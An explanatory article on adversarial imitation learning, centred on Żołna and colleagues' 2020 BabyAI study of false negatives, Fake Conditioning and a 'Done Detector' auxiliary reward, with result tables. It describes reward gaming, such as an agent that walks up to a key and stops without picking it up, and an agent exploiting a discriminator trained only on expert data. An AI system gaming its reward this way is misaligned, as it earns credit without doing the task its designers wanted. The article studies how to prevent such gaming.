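# Auxiliary discriminators against reward gaming in imitation learning: detecting unfinished episodes and judging behaviour without the instruction

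## How a classifier trained on demonstrations becomes a reward

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recorded examples of an expert at work. It suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score with a formula. In one branch, adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. However, an agent can sometimes raise this output without getting better at the task. One remedy is to add auxiliary discriminators, each of which scores a single narrow property of behaviour, such as whether an attempt is finished. Their scores are combined with the main discriminator's in the reward. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) introduced two such classifiers for agents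 that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simulated two-dimensional grid world.

An agent's policy is the part that chooses its actions. An episode, or trajectory, is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of one attempt to its end. A demonstration is an episode in which an expert carries out a given instruction.

### Cloning and its compounding errors

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, needs no reward. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning dataset and trains a network, the policy, to predict the expert's action from each observation. The agent never has to act in its environment during training.

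A policy's own actions determine what it observes next, so its mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy learns to steer a car from a careful driver's recordings. A small mistake carries the car toward the verge, where the recordings contain few views, so the next prediction is less reliable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it runs on its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected from multiplying the error rate by the number of steps. The paper's remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, collects the expert's preferred action for every state the learner reached,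 and retrains on the growing dataset. This requires an expert who is available to supply those actions.

The quadratic growth is not inevitable, though. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every time step, their bound on the policy's shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward per episode stays within a fixed range, the bound does not grow at all. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make their cloned policies worse. The guarantee assumes that the policy network can represent the expert exactly, and the quadratic growth can return if the expert acts with some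 randomness. Foster and colleagues still expect cloning's instabilities to arise in practice.

### From classifier to reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses a setting where the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, receives no reward and cannot consult the expert, so DAgger does not help. An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is best and then trains a policy on it. Many versions require a great deal of computation because they run a full round of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) each time they adjust the cost. GAIL interleaves the two steps. It borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

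Training repeats a short loop. The current policy acts in the environment and produces some episodes. The discriminator D takes a gradient step toward telling those episodes from the demonstrations. Then the policy takes a step toward behaviour that the updated discriminator scores as expert-like, using a reinforcement-learning rule that limits how far the policy can move at once. With D between 0 and 1, and high for the expert, the discriminator minimises

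L(D) = E_agent(−log(1 − D)) + E_expert(−log D),

where E_agent and E_expert are averages over agent and expert examples. The policy maximises the reward

r = −log(1 − D),

usually with a small bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its choices somewhat random so that it goes on exploring. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with D high for the agent and log D as a cost. Swapping D for 1 − D gives the formulas here.) As D approaches 1 the reward grows without limit, so Żołna and colleagues add a small constant that keeps it finite.

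What does a perfectly trained discriminator output? Take one behaviour, and let p_E be the probability that the expert produces it and p_A the probability that the agent does. If expert and agent examples carry equal weight, this behaviour contributes

−p_E log D − p_A log(1 − D)

to the loss. The contribution is smallest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which means p_E / D = p_A / (1 − D), and solving for D gives

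D = p_E / (p_E + p_A).

D outputs 0.75 for a behaviour three times as common in the expert as in the agent. Once the two are indistinguishable, p_E equals p_A for every behaviour, and D always outputs 0.5. Substituting the formula for D into the reward gives log(1 + p_E / p_A), so the policy earns most for behaviour that the expert shows often and the agent still shows rarely.

In that expression, the discriminator measures how much more typical a behaviour is of the expert than of the current agent. No term refers to the task, so the reward favours success only because experts usually succeed.

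Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control problems. On the hardest, in which a humanoid body has to learn to move, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got past 60% of expert performance. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

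Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, modelled the training loop as a system of differential equations and proved that, even with unlimited data, GAIL does not settle at the end state the algebra predicts, where D is 0.5 and the policy equals the expert. The cause is the entropy bonus. When D is 0.5 everywhere, every behaviour earns the same reward, so only the bonus still acts on the policy. It pushes the policy toward randomness, and in practice training curves oscillate.

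### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce that instability. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept the discriminator and changed the formula that converts its output into a reward. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose and recombine candidate formulas as code, trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a miniature version of Space Invaders, and kept those whose policies came closest to the demonstrations. The best formula was 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), where x is log(p_E / p_A), and they named the resulting method DAIL. Evaluating both formulas at a few points shows the difference.

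| Frequency of the behaviour, expert : agent | D | GAIL reward | DAIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

GAIL still gives noticeable reward for behaviour in the bottom row, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random policies, while DAIL gives almost none. On the game used for the search, DAIL raised normalised returns by 12.5% over GAIL, and it also did well on games and simulated robots outside the search. However, DAIL beat GAIL with only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator (constraining it so that it does not overfit). The formula also has no convergence guarantee.

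The ten demonstrations per task in that study came from a trained policy, which is another reason for caution. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. The quality and coverage of the demonstrations also matter. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) objects that adversarial methods can make an agent copy its teacher so closely that it follows a trajectory unsuited to its current state.

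In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise both large rewards and large departures from a reference policy. They prove that the remaining error, measured on that penalised objective, shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N for K practice episodes and N demonstrations. Earlier general guarantees shrank only with the square roots of K and N. They also acknowledge that cloning's successes show practice in the environment is not always necessary. Where it is necessary, it still takes many episodes, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tries to reduce that number by pretraining the policy and the reward together.

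The approach has spread beyond control problems. *FAIL* (2026) applies it to image generation, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses a method for training language models in the same terms.

### Adding the instruction

In instruction-conditioned imitation, an agent handles many tasks, so both the policy and the discriminator receive the instruction c to identify the current one. The policy chooses actions given its observations and c, and the discriminator scores the pair (c, τ), where τ is the trajectory. The loss is the same, with D(c, τ) in place of D. If each instruction appears as often in the demonstrations as in the agent's episodes, the best discriminator again outputs p_E / (p_E + p_A), but both probabilities are now conditioned on the instruction. For example, walking to the red ball is expert-like after "go to the red ball" but not after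 "go to the yellow key".

Training an instruction-following agent by ordinary reinforcement learning requires a program that checks whether the agent has carried out each instruction, and writing it takes more work as the vocabulary grows. A learned classifier could do the checking instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes several systems that learn a reward from instructions. In one, a discriminator distinguishes goal states from states the policy visits, and the agent receives reward for reaching states the discriminator classifies as goals.

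A single snapshot is not always enough to judge whether the agent followed the instruction. One BabyAI instruction is "pick up a box in front of you", where "in front" refers to the agent's position at the start, so the final view alone doesn't show whether it took the right box. Żołna and colleagues therefore gave their discriminator a memory and trained it on entire episodes. As a result, its scores for half-finished episodes are unreliable, and the policy receives its reward only at the last step.

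### Gaming, and rewards for narrower questions

Gaming means raising the learned reward without doing the task better. The literature also calls it reward hacking.

Suppose an agent is instructed to fetch a key. In every demonstration, the expert crosses the room, stops in front of the key and picks it up. The untrained agent wanders and rarely gets near it. A discriminator can separate the expert's episodes from the agent's almost perfectly by checking whether the key is close by and straight ahead at the end, so checking for the pick-up as well would barely reduce its loss. The policy then learns to walk up to the key and stop without picking it up, and the discriminator still outputs a value near 1.

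Ordinary GAIL has a built-in correction for this kind of reward gaming. Episodes in which the agent walks up to the object and stops soon enter the training data as negative examples, so the discriminator has to find another difference between them and the demonstrations, most likely the missing pick-up. But the correction depends on labelling everything the agent does as a failure, so any successes become false negatives. A remedy for these false negatives, called Fake Conditioning, builds negative examples by pairing episodes with the wrong instructions, which weakens the correction.

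The reward formula alone can distort an agent's behaviour, whatever the discriminator has learned. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent that collects it at every step can gain by prolonging an episode. Formulas that give mostly negative rewards have the reverse effect. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is why two of their baselines did badly on the miniature games, where ending an episode early limits the total penalty. Giving the reward only at the last step, as in the BabyAI study, removes the incentive to stay alive just to collect reward.

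The primary reward is the score meant to express the task itself, whether a programmer wrote it or a discriminator learned it. An auxiliary reward is an extra score for one narrow property, mixed with the primary reward. The two differ in purpose but can use the same formula. In the BabyAI study, every discriminator, main or auxiliary, gives a reward of −log(1 − D). Auxiliary rewards were already in use before 2020. The systems that Luketina and colleagues surveyed used them to speed up learning where the environment's own reward was rare, for instance by scoring whether a stretch of behaviour matched a written description. Żołna and colleagues instead wanted them to discourage the degenerate behaviour that an imperfect primary reward might produce.

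An extra classifier can be more trustworthy than the one it supplements, mostly because of its training data. Whether an agent has done what an instruction asks is a broad question, and without a programmed check nobody can label the agent's own episodes correctly. The extra classifier only has to detect whether a demonstration has been cut off early. Its labels are dependable and need no annotation, because whoever prepares the data does the cutting, so no successful episode ends up among the failures by accident. The examples also stay the same as the policy improves, so the classifier does not have to keep adapting to changing data.

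When a classifier judges only a narrow question, an agent can score highly and still fail the task completely. For example, a classifier that judges only style of movement should give the highest score to an agent that moves exactly as an expert would, but toward the wrong object.

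## The main reward in BabyAI and the two ways it can be gamed or misled

BabyAI suits the study of learned rewards because it already has a programmed reward. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) defines a small artificial subset of English with about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions and provides a program that checks whether an agent has carried out a given instruction. Researchers can hide this check from the agent, train it on a learned reward instead, and then use the check to count its real successes.

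### The levels and the demonstrations

The world is a grid containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. At each step the agent receives the instruction and a description of the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it. It can turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, open a door, or declare itself done. BabyAI has 19 levels, from a single 6 × 6 room to mazes of nine rooms with locked doors. Żołna and colleagues concentrated on three single-room levels.

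| Level | Example instruction | Mean length of a demonstration (steps) | Full set (thousands) | 1/8 | 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | go to the yellow key | 5.0 | 125 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| PickupLoc | pick up a box in front of you | 6.1 | 354 | 44.3 | 5.5 |
| PutNextLocal | put the green ball next to the red key | 12.4 | 250 | 31.3 | 3.9 |

A hand-written bot produces the demonstrations, taking the shortest path it can find and using only information it could have gathered by exploring. The full set for each level is the smallest number of demonstrations with which behavioural cloning succeeded in more than 99% of episodes. These sets are very large for tasks that take a dozen steps or fewer. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that teaching by a human would require at least a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency.

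Żołna and colleagues describe their counts as very close to those in the original BabyAI paper. That is fair for GoToLocal and PutNextLocal, but the original estimate for PickupLoc was 204,000 to 241,000, well below their 354,000. The counts also depend on the agent's network. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised cloning's success on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4% with three small changes to the network. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) still uses all three levels to test language models.

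The main discriminator is a recurrent network that takes in the instruction, the observation and the agent's action at each step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It needs this memory in PutNextLocal because putting the green ball next to the red key can leave the same final scene as putting the red key next to the green ball, and only the earlier steps show which object the agent moved.

The agent ends an episode by choosing a Done action, which Żołna and colleagues also added to the end of every demonstration. BabyAI's programmed reward and the discriminator's reward both come only at the end of an episode, so the researchers could reuse the original agent's network and training settings without further tuning.

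### Successes labelled as failures

GAIL labels every agent episode a failure. This does little harm early in training, because an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds and the discriminator can learn that success distinguishes the expert. As the agent improves, it produces more successful episodes that GAIL still labels failures. These false negatives lower the score of the behaviour that the reward should encourage.

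Suppose, as a simplification, that the discriminator could detect only whether an episode succeeded, that the expert always succeeds, and that the agent succeeds in a share s of its episodes. By the formula D = p_E / (p_E + p_A), an optimal discriminator would then give a success a score of 1 / (1 + s). This score falls from 0.99 when the agent succeeds 1% of the time to 0.67 when it succeeds half the time and 0.5 when it always succeeds. The corresponding rewards are 4.6, 1.1 and 0.69. A failure still earns nothing, so even the reduced reward would favour success.

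A real discriminator receives every detail of the episode, though. Once the agent succeeds 99 times in 100, only one negative example in 100 is a failure, and recognising it does little to reduce the loss. To reduce the loss further, the discriminator must separate the agent's successes from the expert's. It can do this by using details unrelated to the task, such as the bot's habit of turning before it walks, or by memorising individual demonstrations. The agent then loses reward for lacking those details. Żołna and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a successful episode can score as low as a failed one. They observed that GAIL's performance became unstable just as the agent reached high success rates.

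Oracle Filtering is a diagnostic that tests whether false negatives cause GAIL's shortfall. It uses BabyAI's programmed check to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's training data. The policy still receives only the discriminator's reward. With 1/64 of the demonstrations, filtering raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% on GoToLocal, from 60.4% to 98.2% on PickupLoc and from 26.9% to 66.7% on PutNextLocal. Since the filter was the only difference, this is strong evidence that false negatives cause much of the shortfall.

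The problem occurs even when there is only one instruction. On GoToRedBall, a simpler level where the agent always has to reach a red ball, filtering raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest demonstration set.

The explanation fits PutNextLocal less well. Żołna and colleagues state that filtering solves every level with 1/8 of the data, but they report 93.1% for PutNextLocal at that size and 97.4% with the full set. Something besides false negatives must be limiting the agent on that level.

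The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. Each result is an average of three runs, and some figures differ between two versions of the study. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), the two-page version, reports 64.6% for GAIL on GoToLocal with the smallest set and 84.2% for Oracle Filtering on PutNextLocal, compared with 52.3% and 66.7% in the full study. Filtering helps greatly in both versions. In the full study, training stopped after ten evaluations at 99% success or after 48 hours, so it is unknown whether a solved level would have stayed solved. This matters because the problem grows worse as the agent improves.

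### Guessing which negatives are false

Oracle Filtering is not a practical remedy because it depends on the programmed check that imitation learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, had already encountered false negatives and tried to identify them from the discriminator's scores. Their system, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trained agents in a 5 × 5 grid world called GridLU. A typical instruction is to get a red circle directly above a blue square. The expert examples were snapshots of finished arrangements instead of whole episodes, and the agent received a reward of 1 in any state where D exceeded 0.5.

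Before each update of the discriminator, AGILE ranks a batch of the agent's states by score, discards the highest, and uses the rest as negative examples. The best setting kept 25% of the states. With it, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and the discriminator's agreement with a programmed check peaked at 99.5%. When AGILE kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. One would expect this pattern from false negatives, because they become common only once the agent is good.

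However, a high score can also mean that the agent has found an error in the discriminator, and AGILE then discards the example that would have corrected the error. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that discarding too many negatives may remove the most informative ones, and recommend adjusting the share for each task.

Some errors may even have helped. During the first 20 million steps, the false positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on the share kept. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that this lenient early reward gave the agent easier targets. That would explain why AGILE learned faster than a basic agent trained on the programmed reward. However, the agent with the programmed reward reached 99.9% success when it was also trained to predict rewards.

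The discriminator can also avoid deciding which individual episodes succeeded. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the agent's experience as unlabelled, meaning an unknown mixture of good and bad examples. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes out the resulting loss for a reward model that separates success from failure. If a share η of the unlabelled episodes are successes and those successes resemble the demonstrations, then

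(1 − η) E_failure(−log(1 − D)) = E_unlabelled(−log(1 − D)) − η E_expert(−log(1 − D)).

The left side is the part of the loss that would normally require labelled failures. The right side is the loss on all unlabelled episodes minus the part due to successes. Computing it requires a value for η, which the paper sets to 0.5 throughout. A constant is reasonable for a fixed collection of recordings, but an improving agent succeeds more and more often, so a constant would soon be wrong.

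### Swapping the instruction

Fake Conditioning uses the fact that an episode can succeed only relative to an instruction, and it requires no guesses about individual episodes or estimate of the success rate.

Suppose the agent receives the instruction "go to the yellow key" and reaches the key. Ordinary GAIL would use this success as a negative example. Agent FC first replaces the instruction with another chosen at random, such as "go to the red ball". The episode is a failure for the new instruction, so the negative label is now correct. If the agent had failed to reach the key, the swapped pair would almost certainly be a failure too, so no one has to check. The positive examples are still demonstrations with their own instructions. Writing c for the true instruction and c̃ for the replacement, the loss is

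L_AgentFC(D) = E_agent(−log(1 − D(c̃, τ))) + E_expert(−log D(c, τ)).

Expert FC takes both kinds of example from the demonstrations. A demonstration of "go to the yellow key" is a positive example with that instruction and a negative example with "go to the red ball":

L_ExpertFC(D) = E_expert(−log(1 − D(c̃, τ))) + E_expert(−log D(c, τ)).

This loss uses no agent episodes, so the training is no longer adversarial, and the discriminator can finish training before the agent starts. In both methods, the policy always acts on the true instruction, and only the discriminator's training data contains swapped instructions.

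A swapped pair can still be a success. "Pick up a red box" and "pick up the box in front of you" may refer to the same box, in which case one episode satisfies both instructions. Żołna and colleagues claim only that a swapped pair is very likely to be unsuccessful.

A task with only one instruction has no other to swap in, but the agent can be trained on a larger family of tasks that includes it. Żołna and colleagues trained an agent on all the GoToLocal instructions, using Agent FC and a Done Detector, and then tested it on GoToRedBall. With the smallest demonstration set, it succeeded in 98.9% of episodes, although few of the demonstrations involved a red ball.

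### What each discriminator estimates

The losses for ordinary GAIL, Agent FC and Expert FC differ only in their negative examples, so one calculation covers all three. Let P₊(c, τ) be the probability of the pair (c, τ) among the positive examples and P₋(c, τ) its probability among the negatives. As before, the best discriminator is D = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋), so its log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), equal log(P₊ / P₋). The log-odds are zero when D is 0.5, positive above that and negative below.

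The following derivation assumes that each instruction c appears with the same frequency q(c) in the demonstrations, the agent's episodes and the replacements. It also allows a replacement to match the true instruction by chance. The actual method excludes such matches, so the derivation is idealised.

In all three cases the positive pairs have probability q(c) p_E(τ | c). The negative pairs in ordinary GAIL have probability q(c) p_A(τ | c). In Agent FC the instruction is independent of the episode, so the probability is q(c) p_A(τ), where p_A(τ) is the agent's chance of producing τ averaged over all instructions. Expert FC has q(c) p_E(τ) instead. The factor q(c) cancels, and the log-odds are:

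- Ordinary GAIL: log [p_E(τ | c) / p_A(τ | c)]
- Agent FC: log [p_E(τ | c) / p_A(τ)]
- Expert FC: log [p_E(τ | c) / p_E(τ)]

If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the two probabilities in GAIL's ratio are equal, so its log-odds are zero for every successful episode. In Agent FC, p_A(τ) becomes p_E(τ), so its log-odds equal Expert FC's and still depend on whether the episode fits the instruction.

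In the GoToLocal level, for example, an instruction can name any of six colours and three types of object, which gives 18 targets, according to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Go To Local*. If all 18 are equally common and an episode fits only one of them, p_E(τ) is one-eighteenth of p_E(τ | c). The log-odds are then log 18 (about 2.9), D is 18/19 (about 0.95), and the reward is about 2.9. An episode that goes to the wrong object scores zero. GAIL's discriminator would give the successful episode a score of 0.5 and a reward of only 0.69.

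The Agent FC expression also splits into two parts:

log [p_E(τ | c) / p_A(τ)] = log [p_E(τ | c) / p_E(τ)] + log [p_E(τ) / p_A(τ)].

The first part is the Expert FC log-odds, which measure how well the episode fits the instruction. The second part measures how expert-like the episode is regardless of the instruction. Blank Conditioning trains a separate discriminator to estimate it. As the agent's behaviour approaches the expert's, the second part shrinks to zero, leaving only the first.

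### Two weaknesses of swapped instructions

The first weakness arises because a replacement instruction is never the true one. The discriminator therefore never trains on an agent episode paired with the instruction the agent was trying to follow, even though it has to score exactly these pairs when it rewards the policy.

Suppose the agent again walks up to a key without picking it up, but the instruction is "pick up the yellow key". The expert never does this, so the pair is absent from the positive examples. If the agent approaches the yellow key only when the instruction names it, the pair is absent from the negatives as well. P₊ and P₋ are then both zero, so the loss does not determine the score. The network may give a high score because it has learned that episodes ending at a yellow key go with instructions that mention one.

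Agent FC keeps some protection because its negative examples still include agent episodes that stop short, although paired with other instructions. The discriminator can therefore learn that stopping short is a bad sign in general. Expert FC has no such examples, since every episode in its training data ends with the expert completing some task. Its discriminator only has to identify which task, and checking whether the agent completed anything would not reduce its loss.

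The other weakness is that the first observation alone can expose a swap. If the replacement instruction is "go to the red ball" and the room contains no red ball, the discriminator can identify the pair as negative without using the agent's actions. The agent's limited view can hide an object at first, so its absence may take a few steps to establish. The fullest version of GoToLocal in the current documentation has eight objects, the target and seven distractors. At most seven of the 17 replacement instructions can then name an object in the room, so at least 59% of random swaps name an absent one. The shortcut is more common when instructions name two objects. There are 306 ordered pairs of different targets, and a room with eight different objects contains only 56 of them, so at least 82% of swaps would name something missing.

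A discriminator that relies on this shortcut would more likely give every episode a high score than a low one, because the policy always acts on its true instruction, which names objects that are present. Żołna and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the agent gets a low reward whatever it does. In both cases, the reward would not depend on the agent's behaviour. Swapped instructions that name objects in the room reduce this problem, because the discriminator can recognise them only from the agent's actions.

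The auxiliary rewards are meant to address these weaknesses. Żołna and colleagues intended the Done Detector mainly for Agent FC, where swaps may be too easy to spot, and Blank Conditioning for Expert FC, which lacks agent episodes. The policy receives the equally weighted average of the rewards in use.

### Results without auxiliary rewards

The swaps alone already help a great deal in some settings. The table gives success rates in percent.

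| Level and share of demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Agent FC | Expert FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 90.3 | 89.0 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| GoToLocal, full | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 72.5 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| PickupLoc, full | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 94.6 |
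| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 97.9 |
| PutNextLocal, full | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 53.1 |

Agent FC beats GAIL in every row. With 1/8 of the data, it reaches at least 99.0% on all three levels, so its weaknesses matter little there, but they seem to matter more with the smallest datasets. With 1/64 of the data, Agent FC is about nine points behind Oracle Filtering on GoToLocal and PickupLoc. Neither method has many false negatives, but Oracle Filtering still trains on the agent's failures with their true instructions, which probably explains some of the gap.

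On PutNextLocal, Agent FC does better than Oracle Filtering at every size, even though the filter has access to the programmed check, possibly because swaps give the discriminator more practice using the instruction. A clumsy agent's failures often don't look like a demonstration of any task, so the discriminator can reject them without using the instruction. It needs the instruction when the agent competently moves the wrong object, or moves the right object to the wrong place, and swapped successes supply many examples of this kind.

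Expert FC is much less reliable than Agent FC. The two perform similarly on GoToLocal, but on PickupLoc Expert FC does worse than ordinary GAIL, both with 1/8 of the data and with the full set. Overlapping instructions cannot fully explain this result. Different instructions that describe the same object could produce some wrong labels on PickupLoc, but Agent FC has the same problem and does well.

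The worst result is on PutNextLocal, where Expert FC succeeds in 97.9% of episodes with 1/8 of the demonstrations and only 53.1% with all of them. A single failed run cannot account for the drop, because at least two of the three runs must have finished below 80% to give that average. Żołna and colleagues suggest that the agent exploited a discriminator trained only on expert episodes. This fits the drop with extra data, since more demonstrations should make the discriminator better at judging demonstrations but add no examples of the agent's mistakes.

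## A detector for unfinished episodes

Expert FC trains its discriminator only on finished demonstrations, with true and swapped instructions, so it has no examples from which to learn to check whether the agent finished the task. The Done Detector, an additional discriminator, adds this check by separating complete demonstrations from those cut off early. Its score serves as an auxiliary reward. Żołna and colleagues combined it with both Expert FC and Agent FC.

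### Cutting a demonstration into examples

The positive examples are the demonstrations as recorded, each with its own instruction. The negatives are the same demonstrations with the same instructions, but stopped at every possible point before the end.

For instance, a six-step demonstration of "pick up the yellow key" provides one positive example and five negatives. The six steps include the Done action that ends every demonstration in the study.

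| Steps kept | Last action | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left | key some way off | negative |
| 2 | move forward | key closer | negative |
| 3 | move forward | key beside the agent | negative |
| 4 | turn right | key directly in front | negative |
| 5 | pick up | agent holds the key | negative |
| 6 | Done | agent holds the key and has ended the episode | positive |

The loss has the same form as the main discriminator's:

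L_Done(D) = E_cut(−log(1 − D(c, τ))) + E_expert(−log D(c, τ)),

where E_cut is an average over the cut demonstrations. Negatives are plentiful even when demonstrations are scarce. The smallest PickupLoc set has 5,500 demonstrations of about six steps each, which yield roughly 30,000 cuts.

The four-step cut closely resembles a form of gaming that a weak main reward allows, in which the agent walks up to the key and stops. Suppose the main discriminator scores this behaviour 0.93 and a real pick-up 0.95. The rewards, −log(1 − D), are 2.66 and 3.00, so the agent gains little by finishing. If the Done Detector outputs 0.05 and 0.95 for the same two episodes, averaging the rewards from the two discriminators gives 1.36 for stopping short and 3.00 for the pick-up.

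In the five-step cut, the agent already holds the key, so BabyAI's programmed check would count the task as done. The negative label is correct only if "finished" also requires the agent to have chosen Done.

### A reward that does not depend on the agent

Żołna and colleagues state that the detector has no false negatives, because they construct every negative example themselves and none of these examples is successful. The label depends only on where the cut falls, and the data include none of the agent's successes.

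The formula for the best discriminator leads to the same conclusion. If each instruction is equally common among the complete and the cut examples, the log-odds are

log [p_E(τ | c) / p_cut(τ | c)],

where p_cut(τ | c) is the probability that a randomly chosen cut of a demonstration for instruction c is τ. The agent's own probability, p_A, does not appear. In Agent FC it does, so the best discriminator there changes whenever the policy changes.

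One can therefore train the Done Detector before the agent takes its first step, using standard precautions from supervised learning such as stopping when the error on held-out demonstrations starts to rise. Żołna and colleagues suggest this pretraining but leave it to future work. In their experiments, a single network has a separate output for each discriminator, so when they combined the Done Detector with Agent FC, the two shared layers that were still learning from agent episodes. Expert FC with the Done Detector uses no agent episodes, so its whole reward could be fixed in advance.

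However, because the reward is fixed, if the policy finds an unfinished episode that the detector scores as finished, that episode never becomes a negative example and the error remains. Ordinary GAIL would eventually correct the error.

### Results with and without the detector

Żołna and colleagues trained agents with and without the Done Detector on each level and averaged three runs per setting. Each cell shows the success rate in percent without the detector, then with it. The last column is for agents that received both main rewards.

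| Level and share of demonstrations | Agent FC | Expert FC | Agent FC and Expert FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 90.3 → 98.9 | 89.0 → 99.4 | 91.6 → 98.3 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 99.6 → 99.7 | 99.4 → 99.7 | 99.5 → 99.6 |
| GoToLocal, full | 99.5 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.7 | 99.6 → 99.7 |
| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 89.5 → 96.5 | 72.5 → 93.1 | 86.1 → 93.0 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 87.3 → 95.8 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
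| PickupLoc, full | 99.5 → 99.3 | 94.6 → 96.7 | 99.5 → 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 91.4 → 98.2 | 91.0 → 96.9 | 90.1 → 95.5 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 99.1 → 99.6 | 97.9 → 99.0 | 98.5 → 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, full | 99.1 → 99.3 | 53.1 → 99.6 | 99.3 → 99.8 |

With 1/64 of the demonstrations, the detector improves Agent FC by 6.8 to 8.6 points. On GoToLocal and PickupLoc, this narrows Agent FC's gap to Oracle Filtering from about nine points to less than two.

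These gains are probably larger than the noise, but the margin varies. In the two-page version of the study, which does not include the Done Detector, Żołna and colleagues report 85.8%, 89.4% and 94.8% for Agent FC alone with the smallest datasets. These differ from the full study's figures by up to 4.5 points. On PutNextLocal, the detector's gain falls from 6.8 points to 3.4 when measured against the higher of the two Agent FC figures.

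The full study claims that adding the Done Detector always produces a better agent. This holds in 25 of the 27 comparisons in the table. Both exceptions are on PickupLoc with the full dataset, where success drops from 99.5% to 99.3%. Each evaluation during training used 500 episodes, so a 0.2-point drop amounts to one episode per evaluation. But several of the gains are just as small, and training stopped once an agent reached 99% success in ten evaluations, so differences above that level mean little. The detector clearly helps agents that have not yet solved a level. In another 27 comparisons, where the agents also received a Blank Conditioning reward, adding the Done Detector never lowered success by more than 0.1 points.

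The largest improvement is for Expert FC on PutNextLocal with the full dataset, where the success rate rises from 53.1% to 99.6%. This fits the explanation that the agent was exploiting a discriminator that had no examples of unfinished work. But Żołna and colleagues don't separate failures into unfinished tasks and wrong objects, so it is not certain that the detector helped by preventing early stops.

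Expert FC with the Done Detector also solved GoToLocal with 1/64 of the data, which Agent FC narrowly failed to do. On PickupLoc with the full dataset, Expert FC with the detector reached 96.7%, below ordinary GAIL's 98.2%, although Żołna and colleagues write that every Fake Conditioning method with the Done Detector clearly outperforms GAIL.

No one seems to have published a replication of these results, and no later system seems to use the detector under its original name. The direct evidence therefore comes from three single-room levels and demonstrations by one hand-written bot.

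### Cut demonstrations as positive examples

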